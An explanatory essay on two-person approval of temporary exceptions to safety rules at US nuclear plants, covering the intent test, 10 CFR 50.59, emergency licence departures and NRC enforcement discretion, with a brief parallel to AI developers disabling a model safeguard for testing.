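# Two-person approval of temporary exceptions to safety rules, from nuclear plants to AI developers

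## What a temporary exception is, and why it takes two approvers

A temporary exception is permission to depart from a written safety rule for a stated purpose and period, while the rule stays in force. Organisations grant these exceptions because written rules cannot cover every condition and the full process for changing a rule can take weeks. Many require two-person approval, in which two qualified people must each review and authorise the departure before it happens. A wider review then follows by a deadline. At least some American nuclear power plants worked this way by the early 1980s, mostly for small changes to operating procedures.

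In this invented example, an operator at a nuclear plant is following a written procedure to refill a tank of cooling water at two in the morning. The next step is to open a certain valve, but a maintenance crew has taken it apart and will not finish before the afternoon. A valve on a parallel line would fill the tank just as well, but the procedure doesn't cover it. The plant's review committee, which normally examines every change to a procedure, meets next week. If the water level falls much further before then, the plant's licence requires the operating crew to shut down the reactor.

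Ameren's *Callaway Energy Center Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook*, written for staff at a plant in Missouri, allows a single supervisor to mark a step "not applicable" when equipment is out of service. The step must clearly be unnecessary, and skipping it must not change the intent, the method or the later steps. The crew can't use this rule because the tank does need water. They can stop, improvise, or change the procedure quickly.

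Callaway staff have standing instructions to stop first, put the equipment in a safe condition and ask a supervisor. This is a reasonable first step, but it only delays the decision about what to do next, and in a running plant stopping carries its own risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, holds that a plant is safest either at power or shut down. Moving between the two may increase risk, according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. NRC staff guidance also allows for unforeseen and temporary situations in which strict compliance is "neither the correct nor the safest course". Both texts concern licence conditions and do not show that a half-filled tank is dangerous, but they do show that the NRC considers a forced shutdown to carry some risk.

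If the operator improvises and opens the parallel valve, the choice may well be right, but nobody else has checked it. The operator is deciding alone under conditions that Ameren says make mistakes more likely, including time pressure, departures from routine and workarounds. The paperwork also no longer matches the plant. The day shift will read a completed procedure and believe the water came through the first valve, or will find the parallel valve open and not know why.

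A quick change to the procedure avoids the mismatch, because the crew writes the substitution down and somebody approves it before anyone touches the valve. The danger is that the few people working at night know less than the committee. A chemist might have seen at once that the parallel line carries untreated water. The committee can cancel the change next week, but by then the plant will have been using untreated water for days.

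### Changes, exceptions and amendments

The crew's quick rewrite is a temporary change, which is a short-lived alteration to an approved procedure that staff put into use before the normal full review. Under the technical specifications of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which form part of its licence (NRC, 1987), the plant's committee ordinarily reviewed a procedure change and the superintendent approved it before use. Staff could make a temporary change only if it was minor and kept the procedure's intent.

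A change fails the intent test if it alters what the procedure is meant to achieve. NRC's *Temporary Change Approval Form* (1982), a one-page form from an American plant, includes the test as a yes-or-no box, and a change marked "yes" cannot be issued without the committee and the superintendent. In the illustration, swapping one valve for another passes because the tank still fills, but deciding that the tank can do with less water would fail, however sensible it seemed at the time.

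An exception permits a departure from a rule without changing its text. The regulator's own version is the notice of enforcement discretion. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes a process for "unanticipated temporary noncompliances" with licence conditions, in which the condition stays in the licence but the regulator temporarily does not enforce it. A temporary change, by contrast, gives the operator a written step to follow, and anyone who comes later can compare the plant with it. When an exception is in force, the practice no longer matches the rule and the record of the permission is the only explanation, so that record has to state what may happen, to which equipment, for what reason and until when.

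An amendment is a lasting change to the rule, made through the full approval process. For a reactor licence, the regulations cited in the NRC's instructions to staff require a formal application, notice for public comment and consultation with the state. Plant procedures have a lighter process, but at Duane Arnold a temporary change still had to go through the ordinary route of committee and superintendent to become permanent. Without that requirement, a plant could keep renewing a small departure until it was in effect a new rule, though nobody had approved it as one.

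Follow-up review and expiry are two ways to keep a temporary departure temporary. Follow-up review is the wider review that must confirm or cancel a temporary change within a fixed time after it takes effect. Expiry is the date on which an exception lapses unless someone approves it again. The 1982 form has both, with an expiration date 45 to 60 days out and spaces below it for the committee and the superintendent to sign. If nobody holds the follow-up review, the change stays in force, but permission with an expiry date ends even if everyone forgets the date. It ends only on paper, so someone still has to take the altered page out of the binder and put the equipment back. An organisation that relies on expiry alone will also not learn whether the departure was a good idea.

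### Approval, joint action, checking and committee review

In two-person approval, two people decide whether a departure from a safety rule should happen at all. Several other controls also put two or more people on a task, and official terms do not distinguish between them, so it is easy to believe that an organisation has two-person approval when it has a different control.

Joint action requires two people to be present while the work is done. The best-known example is the two-person concept for American nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones" in which at least two authorised people must be present during any task, each able to detect a wrong act promptly. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. Power plants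 use a similar practice called concurrent verification, which Ameren prescribes where a wrong action would cause immediate and irreversible harm. The performer and verifier read the step together, agree on the component and state their agreement before the performer acts. These procedures check that an instruction is carried out correctly, not that the instruction itself is sound. Two operators standing at the parallel valve can make sure that they open only that valve without considering whether the line behind it is suitable. The people who approve the change, by contrast, don't need to be at the valve.

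The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, uses the term "dual authorization" for both joint action and approval by two people. Its glossary entry, NIST's *dual authorization*, requires the "presence and actions" of at least two authorised people. Its catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has a control of the same name that requires the approval of two authorised individuals, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. A company may therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it has dual authorization without the auditor learning which of the two it requires.

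In independent verification, a second person goes to the component alone after the work is done and confirms its position. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) defines verification as checking that a component or operation conforms to established criteria, which normally come from the procedure or a checklist. (The department now lists the guide as archived, but its reasoning still holds.) A temporary change alters those criteria. A verifier using the altered page can accurately report that the parallel valve is open, as the page requires, even if the page is wrong. Checking also comes too late for some departures from the rules. If untreated water has already entered the tank, an accurate report of the valve's position does little to help.

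A committee does judge whether the change is sound, and it has far more knowledge than two people. NRC's *Administrative Controls* describes the review committee at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which has nine members with experience across eight fields, from operations and maintenance to chemistry and radiation safety. It must meet at least monthly and needs its chairman and four others for a quorum. The chairman can call an extra meeting, but five suitable people are hard to assemble at night. The Limerick committee advises the plant manager on nuclear safety, whereas in a two-person approval either person can block the change by declining to sign. Two-person approval is faster but lacks most of the committee's breadth of experience, so the committee has to review the change afterwards.

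### What the second approver is for

One purpose of requiring two approvers is to catch honest mistakes. According to the DOE guide, any operator can err, however proficient, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The guide is about valve positions, and its argument applies less well to approvals. A verifier can see whether a valve is open or shut, but deciding whether a parallel line is an acceptable substitute takes judgement, and two experienced people can share the same gap in their knowledge. How much a second reviewer adds in practice has to be measured, and it varies a good deal with the task.

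The other purpose is to stop one person from waiving a rule alone. The U.S. Air Force's two-person concept serves both purposes, since it exists so that a lone individual cannot perform an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Security standards emphasise unauthorised acts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes separation of duties as a way to address the abuse of authorised privileges and make it harder for anyone to do damage without an accomplice.

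An unsafe exception is more likely to come from a competent, well-meaning supervisor who has promised that the unit will be at full power by morning than from a saboteur. The supervisor has the authority to approve the change and a strong reason to want it approved, and may not notice how much that reason is affecting their technical judgement. With a second approver, the supervisor has to make the case to someone who can say no. Often that will be enough, because "we are behind schedule" sounds less convincing aloud than in one's head.

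The second approver needs knowledge of the system to catch an error, but resisting schedule pressure also takes some independence from the schedule and the standing to refuse a colleague who may be senior. A deputy on the same shift, working for the same manager towards the same restart, is well placed to spot a wrong valve number but badly placed to object to the hurry. The Duane Arnold rule did more to ensure knowledge than independence. It drew both approvers from the plant's management staff and required one of them to hold a senior operator's licence, which the federal regulator grants to people who direct a reactor's operation.

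Both purposes depend on the second person judging independently. For errors, let *p* be the chance that the first approver misses a given flaw, and *q* the chance that the second misses it when the first already has. The flaw then gets past both with probability *p* × *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver working alone would miss one flaw in ten. If the first approver's mistake has no influence on the second, *q* is also one in ten, and one flaw in a hundred gets through. If the second approver always trusts the first, *q* is 1, and one flaw in ten gets through, the same as with a single signature. The degree to which one reviewer's mistake makes the other more likely to make the same mistake is called dependence, and signature blocks do not record it.

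According to the DOE guide, a verifier who watches an operator read the step, check the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, although the operator may have misread the label. To prevent this dependence, the guide recommends separating the two people by time and distance. Where the work does not allow that, each should identify the component independently before they agree on the action. Ameren also bars anyone who acted as a peer checker, watching a colleague do the job, from later serving as the independent verifier of the same action.

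An approver who receives a form that already has one signature, while a colleague at the desk explains why the change is fine, is in much the same position as the watching verifier. The same remedy works fairly well here, because the second approver can read the procedure and the proposed change alone and form a view before hearing the first approver's. It helps less with the supervisor with the promised restart, because an approver can form an independent view and still sign despite it, out of deference or fatigue. Other rules govern who can be paired. The U.S. Air Force does not allow two people with only interim certification to form a team, and the NIST control on dual authorization suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion.

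AI developers face the same problem when a team wants to switch off a safeguard (a measure that prevents or detects harm by an AI system) to test what a model does without it. The test may be worth running and the full review may be slow, but the people who understand the test best often have a deadline that depends on it. If one of them can approve the exception alone, nobody else has to ask whether the safeguard needs to be off or who will turn it back on.

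## The American nuclear rule for temporary procedure changes

American plants wrote their rule for temporary changes into the administrative section of the technical specifications, the part of the licence that covers staffing, procedures, reviews and records. In its usual form the rule sets three conditions:

- The change does not alter the intent of the procedure.
- Two members of the plant's management staff approve it, and at least one of them holds a senior reactor operator's licence on the unit affected.
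- The plant documents the change, reviews it and approves it within 14 days.

At the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia, the last condition required a review by the plant's review board and the plant manager's signature, according to a *Licensee Event Report* (1982) that Hatch filed with the NRC after missing the deadline. The rule covers only procedures. A separate provision, described in the Federal Register notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, allows a single licensed senior operator to decide to depart from the licence itself in an emergency.

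### The intent test

The intent test allows the two people on the night shift to change how a procedure achieves its purpose, but not the purpose, which the committee and the plant manager have already approved.

Salem Study System's *AD-AA-101-101 — OTSC Process* gives examples from the Salem plant in New Jersey, where staff call a temporary change an "on-the-spot change". If a step cites the wrong attachment, staff may correct the reference on the spot. They may not alter an inspection hold point, a step where work must stop until an inspector has looked at it. These examples come from unofficial draft notes reconstructed from exam questions, so they are weak evidence of Salem's exact wording.

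Suppose a maintenance procedure has a hold point for an inspection just before mechanics close a pump casing. The inspector is busy, so the crew would like to move the inspection to the end of the job. The mechanics would fit the same parts in the same order, and the pump might well run perfectly, but nobody would have inspected the inside. Moving that one line fails the test because the procedure was meant to produce an inspected pump.

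The Salem notes also allow staff to add clarifying text or to raise the level of management approval on the spot. The test doesn't depend on how much text changes, so a long explanatory paragraph can pass where a one-line change fails.

Whether a change passes depends on how the approvers describe the procedure's purpose. In the earlier illustration, filling the tank through the parallel line passes if the purpose is to fill the tank, but fails if the purpose is to fill it with treated water and the parallel line carries untreated water. An operating procedure may not state its purpose in that much detail, so the approvers have to supply the detail, and they may want the job finished. An approver who wrongly finds no change of intent may put into use a change that the two approvers had no authority to make, while the opposite mistake causes a delay.

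### The two approvers

The senior reactor operator must be licensed on the affected unit because neighbouring reactors can differ. Hatch, for example, has two reactors with separate licences. Even where two units share a design, one may have a pump out of service or a recently replaced valve. Somebody licensed only on Unit 1 could know the general procedure well and still approve a step that doesn't work on Unit 2.

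The licensed approver is usually the person who best knows the plant's current condition. A senior operator directing the shift knows what equipment is unavailable, which licence limits apply and what other work is going on, and will have to manage the consequences if the new step goes wrong. A second *Licensee Event Report* (1982) from Hatch calls one temporary change to a procedure for a radioactive-waste monitor an "SRO change", after the senior reactor operator.

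The other approver doesn't need a licence, so the plant can choose someone whose knowledge complements the senior operator's, such as the head of chemistry for a water-system procedure or a maintenance manager for a repair procedure. A manager from outside the control room may also notice an assumption that everyone on the shift shares. But the rule usually requires only that this person be a member of the management staff, so a second supervisor from the same shift can qualify.

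The rule for ordinary procedure changes at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey emphasised technical knowledge, whereas the usual rule for temporary changes relies on rank and one operating licence. The specifications reproduced in AmerGen's *Oyster Creek Technical Specification Change Request No. 336* (2007) required someone knowledgeable in the affected area to prepare each substantive change and someone else to review it for adequacy. Technical reviewers had to meet an industry qualification standard or have seven years' experience in their field. The reviewer could still come from the same division as the author, so the rule did not guarantee much independence.

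### What a review can do after the fact

The wider organisation first looks at the change in the 14-day review, and by then the crew may have finished using it. A two-hour test with a substituted step, for example, is over long before the committee reads about the substitution. The reviewers can't prevent that use, but they still have several things to decide.

If the change is still in force, the committee can recommend that the plant keep it, correct it or cancel it. If the job is over, the committee considers whether the result is acceptable. In the tank example, a chemist might ask for a water sample, and the plant might have to drain the tank if the sample is bad. For the pump, the committee could have the mechanics open the casing again so that an inspector can look inside.

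The committee also reviews the approvers' judgement. It may conclude that the change altered the procedure's intent, in which case the two approvers should not have used the short route, even if nothing went wrong. Such a finding is worth recording because the same pair may soon face a similar request.

If a review committee met only monthly, the minimum at Limerick, roughly half of all temporary changes would miss the 14-day deadline. A change made the day after a meeting would wait about four weeks. A plant under the usual rule therefore has to call extra meetings or schedule them more often. Until the review, only two people have signed off on the change, and the crew can use it as many times as the work requires.

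### A completed form from 1982

The temporary-change form in the NRC's public files shows how one plant put these conditions on paper. Staff signed it in December 1982. Nothing on the page conclusively identifies the plant.

The form starts with a number for the temporary change and a page count, followed by the number, revision and title of the procedure. The revision matters because a change written against an old version may refer to steps that have since moved. The initiator then writes the requested change and, in a separate field, the reason for it. Separate fields help an approver who accepts the reason, such as an unavailable valve, but doubts the proposed workaround.

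The form has two yes-or-no questions below the reason. The first is the intent question, and the second is whether the change involves an "unreviewed safety question", a term from federal regulations for a change that needs the regulator's approval in advance. Both are explained on the back of the page. If the answer to either is "yes", the change can't go through the short route.

The initiator also marks whether the change should become permanent. This distinguishes a workaround for a broken valve, for example, from the correction of a mistake in the procedure. Only temporary changes have the 45-to-60-day expiry date. For a proposed permanent change, the initiator writes "N/A" in that field, so the change will not expire even if the follow-up review never takes place.

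The initiator signs with a title and date, and then two approvers sign, one from "Shift Supervision" and one a "Management Member". These titles closely match the usual rule, which requires one approver who is running the plant and one who represents its management. The front of the form lacks the one-line instruction needed to bar the initiator from also signing as an approver, so a shift supervisor who proposed a change could apparently also authorise it. Whether the plant forbade this elsewhere is unknown.

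The last block is for approval after the change takes effect. It has places for a section head and the committee chairman where applicable, the number and date of the committee meeting, and the superintendent's signature. An auditor can use the meeting number to find the minutes and see whether the committee discussed the change or merely listed it. The block also records whether the change is approved as written for permanent status, so the initiator's recommendation is not final.

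The form has no field for the review's due date. If this plant had the usual 14-day limit, somebody had to work out the due date from the date of the change and track it elsewhere. The only deadline on the form is the expiry date, which can fall more than six weeks after the review was due. A clerk who relied on the form alone could easily treat the expiry date as the one that mattered.

### The test for the regulator's approval

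The form's safety question comes from section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), which sets out when a plant's owner can change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC first. The baseline is the final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand.

NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), written for the agency's inspectors, sets out the current test in stages. The owner first asks whether another regulation already governs the change. If none does, the owner screens the change for any adverse effect on a function described in the safety report. A change with no effect, or only a beneficial one, needs no further evaluation. If the owner can't rule out an adverse effect, it evaluates the change fully against eight criteria. These include whether the change would cause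 more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction or the radiation dose from an accident.

If a change meets any of the eight criteria, the owner must obtain a licence amendment before making it. The owner can't trade one criterion against another, for example by arguing that an accident would become more likely but less severe. A change that alters the technical specifications needs an amendment whether or not it meets any of the criteria. For changes made without prior approval, the owner keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

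The intent test and 50.59 compare a change with different things, so a change can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the accident analysis in the safety report depends on the water behind the parallel valve for emergency cooling. Opening the valve would still serve the procedure's purpose of filling the tank, but it would reduce that supply, so the plant might need the regulator's approval. By contrast, moving the hold point in the pump inspection changes the intent of the maintenance procedure but may not affect anything in the safety report, in which case the plant's committee can decide without the NRC. Passing 50.59 doesn't excuse a plant from its own review. According to the NRC guidance, most technical specifications required an onsite group to review procedures and changes affecting safety, whether or not the safety report described the equipment.

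The guidance applies 50.59 even to temporary changes to equipment, except alterations that directly support maintenance. Those go through a risk assessment under the NRC's maintenance rule instead. The assessment covers changes to operators' actions and procedures as well as to hardware. An alteration that will remain for more than 90 days with the reactor at power also needs a 50.59 review. The tank crew might qualify for the exception, since a maintenance job has disabled the usual valve. They would have to show that the maintenance requires the parallel line, not just that it would be convenient.

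The 1982 form used an older version of the test, which required an owner to get approval for any change that involved the technical specifications or an unreviewed safety question. A change involved an unreviewed safety question if it increased the probability or consequences of an accident, created the possibility of a new type of malfunction, or reduced the margin of safety behind a technical specification. In February 1999, *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999) set out the NRC staff's proposals for a replacement test, which would drop the term "unreviewed safety question" and allow minimal increases in probability or consequences without approval. The NRC issued the revised rule in October 1999.

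The revision did not give plants a numerical test for probability. The commissioners had meant "minimal" to allow more than "negligible", the threshold in the industry's existing guidance. But Travers acknowledged that qualitative evaluations could not distinguish the two, and that the staff had failed to find a meaningful value for all accidents and malfunctions. The NRC kept the basic approach, and its *IMC 0335* (2021) still guides staff in reviewing changes that owners make without a licence amendment.

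The safety question is the hardest part of the form to answer at night. NRC guidance warns that searching the safety report for key words can miss indirect effects, such as a change in one system that alters conditions around another. A sound evaluation often also draws on documents outside the report, including the regulator's own evaluations and past correspondence with the plant. Two people who need to fill a tank are unlikely to consult all of these. They can recognise an obvious problem, but their answer of "no" is closer to a screening judgement than to a full evaluation.

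At Oyster Creek, the specifications reproduced by AmerGen required independent reviewers to verify that changes made without the NRC's approval had not needed it, but allowed them to do so after the change was in use. The plant could therefore put a change into use before reviewers found that it had needed approval.

### From the licence to the quality-assurance programme

The nuclear industry also put its administrative controls into a standard, ANSI N18.7. According to the foreword of a later edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), work began in 1969, before formal quality-assurance requirements existed for operating plants. Most members of the first drafting group had experience mainly in running reactors. The group set out to define the administrative controls that would preserve the quality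 designed into a plant.

In its guidance, the NRC endorsed a draft of what became the 1972 edition and a separate quality-assurance standard that a mechanical engineers' committee had written. Because there were two endorsed standards, the committees set out to write a single one, which became ANSI N18.7-1976. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.33, whose second revision dates from 1978.

The foreword to N18.7 only partly supports the usual account that the temporary-change rule began in this standard and spread from there into licences. According to the foreword, the administrative sections of licences had historically contained many of the controls later called quality assurance, so some of the standard may have codified what plants were already doing. The foreword does not trace the two-person rule in particular. By the 1990s, the NRC accepted N18.7 as a standard for handling procedure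 changes, and plants often had similar requirements in their technical specifications.

Keeping the rule in the licence made it hard to weaken, but also made small adjustments slow. NRC's *Forwards application for amend to License DPR-63* (2017), a library entry for an undated letter, records one such case. The owner had to apply for a licence amendment so that a branch manager could approve changes to procedures important to nuclear safety. A company that reorganised its departments could face the same process just to update job titles.

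In December 1995 the NRC told plant owners, in a letter titled *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance*, that they could move the requirements for reviewing and approving procedures and procedure changes out of their technical specifications and into their quality-assurance plans. The move was voluntary and required a licence amendment. At a minimum, the plan had to commit the plant to an accepted standard such as N18.7. Any site-specific provisions in the technical specifications that the standard did not duplicate also had to move into the plan. An internal NRC memo circulated the letter with a model safety evaluation, which gave staff a common starting point for handling the requests.

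After the move, a different regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(a), governed changes to the rule. The 1995 version required owners to get the NRC's approval before reducing a commitment in the plan, but not before making other changes. According to the 1995 letter, the staff were already reconsidering that threshold after a petition. A plant could now rename a post or strengthen a review without amending its licence. Dropping the second approver would presumably count as a reduction, but a change in who qualifies as that approver is harder to classify, and the owner is the first to decide whether it needs the NRC's prior approval.

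AmerGen's application twelve years later shows how piecemeal the move could be. The company asked to delete the review and audit sections from the specifications for Oyster Creek and for Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Its approved quality-assurance report already contained equivalent requirements, including a programme of qualified reviewers used across the company's plants. The company cited earlier amendments to administrative controls at Seabrook, St Lucie and Limerick between 2003 and 2005. It kept section 6.8.3, on temporary changes, and removed only that section's references to the deleted clauses. Under the proposal, the short route would stay in the licence, while the wider review system would be in the quality-assurance report.

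AmerGen argued that the new arrangement gave the NRC an equivalent level of authority. This argument is fair for proposals to weaken a commitment, which would still need approval. It is less convincing for changes that the owner doesn't regard as weakening anything, since the licence would have required an amendment for those too. The application also tightened the requirement for reviewers in the company's programme, who could no longer qualify through seven years' experience alone and had to meet the industry standard.

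No single document therefore sets out the rule today. Federal regulations require technical specifications to include administrative controls but, as AmerGen noted, do not list the specific requirements. One plant may have its temporary-change conditions in its licence and another in its quality-assurance programme, and in both cases site procedures give the details. The standard hasn't made plants' rules uniform either. According to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC did not endorse the 1982, 1988, 1994 or 2006 editions through its regulatory guide. Plants kept using the 1976 text, and many obtained approval for their own alternatives to parts of the guide. The society issued another edition in 2012 and reaffirmed it in 2017.

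The practice has continued since these moves. The examples of the intent test in the Salem Study System notes come from an exam question dated 2022, forty years after staff at the unnamed plant filled in their form.

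## Emergencies, licence waivers and the rules of other industries

The ordinary nuclear rule lets two people change a procedure, but not set aside a condition of the plant's licence. To do that, an American plant can use the emergency rule, which needs only one approver, or ask the NRC not to enforce the condition, a request that managers in two parts of the agency must approve.

### One approver in an emergency

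US federal regulations allow a nuclear plant to take reasonable action in an emergency that departs from its licence or technical specifications (10 CFR 50.54(x)). The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand (10 CFR 50.54(y)). Once a plant has permanently closed, a certified fuel handler can approve it instead.

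The phrase "immediately apparent" matters because a crew has to act on what it knows. Even if an engineer finds a compliant alternative the next morning, the departure could still have been lawful if nobody could readily see that alternative at the time.

Before this rule, the NRC's regulations never permitted departures from a licence. *Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's secretary (Chilk, 1982), records the commissioners' approval of a proposal to change that and attaches its text. The commissioners wrote that plant owners were understandably reluctant to act against their licences, and that absolute compliance could interfere with protecting the public.

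The commissioners' example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2. Reactors of that type have accumulators, tanks in which pressurised nitrogen pushes water into the reactor when reactor pressure falls. During the accident the crew needed to isolate the accumulators while the primary system was still at substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited it. The commissioners also had in mind less dramatic conflicts, such as a routine test that fell due during an emergency and could distract the crew or take needed equipment out of service.

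A review group that studied the lessons of Three Mile Island had recommended a firm policy on how licences apply in emergencies. The commissioners followed the recommendation in most respects, but they did not require the agreement of the most senior company and NRC staff available. They considered the company requirement unnecessary because each plant's licence and procedures already identified the people responsible for safe operation. They objected to requiring NRC agreement because it would amount to a licence amendment outside the normal process, and there would be no time for it. They also argued that it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and that the NRC employee who happened to be on site might not be qualified to judge the action.

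A second signature also makes a correct action harder to take. Suppose that each of two approvers would wrongly refuse one necessary action in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. One approver deciding alone would block 10 necessary actions in 100, while requiring both to agree would block 19. Wrongly refusing a temporary procedure change usually delays the job. In a reactor accident, a wrong refusal could lead to core damage, so the case for a second approver is much weaker, even though the decision is more serious.

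### Which person decides

When only one person approves an exception, that person's knowledge matters more. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, argued in comments attached to the 1982 proposal that a senior reactor operator should make the decision. He understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on why the technical specifications existed and how much each mattered. The NRC's final rule, published in 1983, set the minimum rank he wanted.

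The NRC has since interpreted that minimum in a way that partly undercuts his reason for it. In a 2008 draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, agency staff explained that the decision passes up the chain of command when more senior people are available. Those people need neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. A plant manager without the training that Gilinsky considered essential could therefore overrule the person on shift who has it.

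Some in the industry had expected a stricter rule. A template for plant security plans, which the NRC approved in 2004, required the highest-ranking company official to get a licensed senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. This was effectively two-person approval, combining the official's authority with the operator's technical knowledge. According to the 2008 draft, plants may adopt such a process, but the regulation does not require it.

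The newer licensing rules in Part 53 use the same test for an emergency departure, but the approver's minimum rank also depends on the type of reactor. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a "generally licensed reactor operator" can approve a departure at plants that the regulation calls self-reliant. At other operating plants, the approver must be at least a senior operator.

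Paragraph (dd) of section 50.54 allows a similar departure in national-security emergencies. An act of Congress or a presidential order must establish the emergency, and the national command authority designates the objectives through the Commission. The plant does not decide for itself that national security requires the departure, whereas in a safety emergency the person who approves the action also judges whether the danger justifies it.

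### Reporting after the emergency

Under the eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must tell the NRC about an emergency departure from its technical specifications as soon as practical, and always within one hour. A plant that has already reported the event by declaring an emergency need not file a separate one-hour report. While the event continues, staff must immediately report any worsening, whether their protective measures are working, and anything in the plant's behaviour that they do not understand. The NRC can also ask them to keep a communication channel open.

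The plant must then file a written report within 60 days. The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a clear narrative with approximate times, the cause of each equipment failure or personnel error where known, and an assessment of the safety consequences. The report must also describe the plant's corrective actions and refer to any previous similar events there.

Outside scrutiny therefore comes much faster than the review of a temporary procedure change, which only the plant's own organisation has to carry out, within 14 days. This lets the NRC help or object while the emergency is still going on. By the time the written report arrives, the action is normally long over and can no longer be cancelled.

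The NRC can use the reports to judge whether the departure was justified. In the proposal that Chilk circulated, the commissioners promised to review every use carefully and accepted that they might disagree with some. They did not intend to take enforcement action unless the plant had acted unreasonably, given all the relevant circumstances. A stricter policy would have brought back the original problem, because an operator who expected punishment for an honest misjudgement would hesitate. But the commissioners conceded that their proposal gave little guidance on when a departure was allowed and no standard for enforcement decisions, and they asked for public comments on both.

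Section 50.54(x) has no time limit in hours. The permission lasts only while the need is immediate and no alternative within the licence is apparent, so someone in the control room has to notice when either condition stops holding.

### When the regulator agrees not to enforce

Suppose a backup generator fails at a plant whose technical specifications allow three days for repairs before the reactor has to shut down. Replacing the faulty part and testing the generator will take four days. The emergency rule does not apply, because nobody is in immediate danger and the plant can comply by shutting down. The plant can instead ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion covering the extra day.

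A notice of enforcement discretion is meant to be a last resort. Under current NRC guidance, dated December 2023, staff should amend the licence instead whenever possible. The agency can issue an emergency amendment without advance public notice if a delay would force a shutdown, and it can shorten the notice period in slightly less urgent cases. Staff may consider a notice of enforcement discretion only if there is too little time for either kind of amendment and compliance would involve something potentially unnecessary or inappropriate, such as a shutdown with no matching safety benefit or a test that does not suit the plant's condition.

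Under the guidance, a plant can't ask for a notice to carry out planned maintenance, troubleshoot a maintenance problem or make operations more convenient. It also can't ask after it has already violated the licence, or after the NRC has refused an amendment on the same issue for technical reasons. The notice can't waive a regulation or allow operation beyond a safety limit in the licence. A plant that already knew about a problem can still request a notice, but staff will ask what it did with that knowledge. An owner who watched the generator deteriorate for months and planned to call the NRC when it broke would have a poor case.

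### What the plant must show

The request must satisfy eight criteria. The plant must explain why a licensing process will not work and why it could not reasonably have avoided the situation. It must identify the condition it will violate and when the repair period ends. It must also show that it understands the cause well, including whether related equipment could have the same fault. In the example, a bad batch of parts might have left the second generator in the same state, which would make the extra day much riskier.

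The plant also has to evaluate the safety and security concerns, including weather and threats to its power supply, and give a repair timeline that it is highly likely to meet. It lists compensatory actions, such as posting fire watches or stopping maintenance on other equipment, and shows that the remaining increase in risk is minimal. It also confirms that the organisation that normally reviews safety issues at the plant has reviewed and approved the request. Unlike the wider review of a temporary procedure change, this review has to happen before the NRC gives its answer. The NRC estimates that supplying the information takes an average of 150 hours of work.

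For the risk criterion, the main measure is the added probability of damage to the reactor core during the extra time:

added probability = (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*

*F*₁ is the estimated frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, *F*₀ is the baseline frequency, and *T* is the length of the requested period. The guideline is an added probability of no more than 5 in 10 million. A separate guideline for a large early release of radioactive material is ten times lower.

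Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and the generator's failure raises it to 10 in 100,000. The difference is 9 in 100,000 per year, or about 2.5 in 10 million per day. One extra day is well within the guideline, two days are just within it, and three days would exceed it. The calculation must include any other equipment out of service at the time, so a pump under repair elsewhere could use up the margin.

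A plant can make a defensible qualitative case instead, because the guideline is not a pass-or-fail test. The NRC calls the overall standard "no net increase" in radiological risk, but its definition allows an increase that stays within the level the NRC accepts during normal maintenance. The standard still requires the plant to compare the extra day with something other than the inconvenience of shutting down.

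### Who decides at the NRC

The head of the relevant NRC regional office can grant the notice, or can delegate the decision to a small number of senior managers. The region must first get agreement from management at the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the headquarters office responsible for reactors. This is also two-person approval, but neither approver works for the company that wants to keep the reactor running.

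To help the managers, risk analysts from the region and headquarters make their own assessment together, try to reach a consensus and explain any differences. The NRC's resident inspector, based at the plant, checks the company's oral claims as far as practicable, for example by looking at equipment or records. Calls normally take place on a recorded line. If a required participant is missing and nobody can substitute, the regional head decides whether to go ahead, normally after consulting a headquarters director. If that director can't be reached either, the guidance lets the regional head consult another member of the regional team, so the check from outside the region is most likely to weaken when people are hard to reach.

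The condition remains binding while the NRC considers the request. If the NRC has not granted the request by the end of the third day, the plant must start to shut down. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, so the company has good reason to call early and bring evidence.

Independence from production matters more here than in an emergency departure, because a company that asks for another day at full power gains commercially from approval, even when the request is technically sound, whereas an operator who breaks a licence condition to cool a damaged core usually isn't acting for commercial gain. The NRC's approvers can consider the argument about unnecessary shutdowns without being responsible for supplying electricity.

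### Time limits and what follows

Under the current guidance, requests for more than five calendar days should be rare and need a specific justification. However, its list of criteria sets the threshold for that justification at 72 hours, and the document doesn't reconcile the two figures. The guidance describes its time periods as guidelines, so neither is an absolute limit. A plant requesting four days would still be wise to include the justification.

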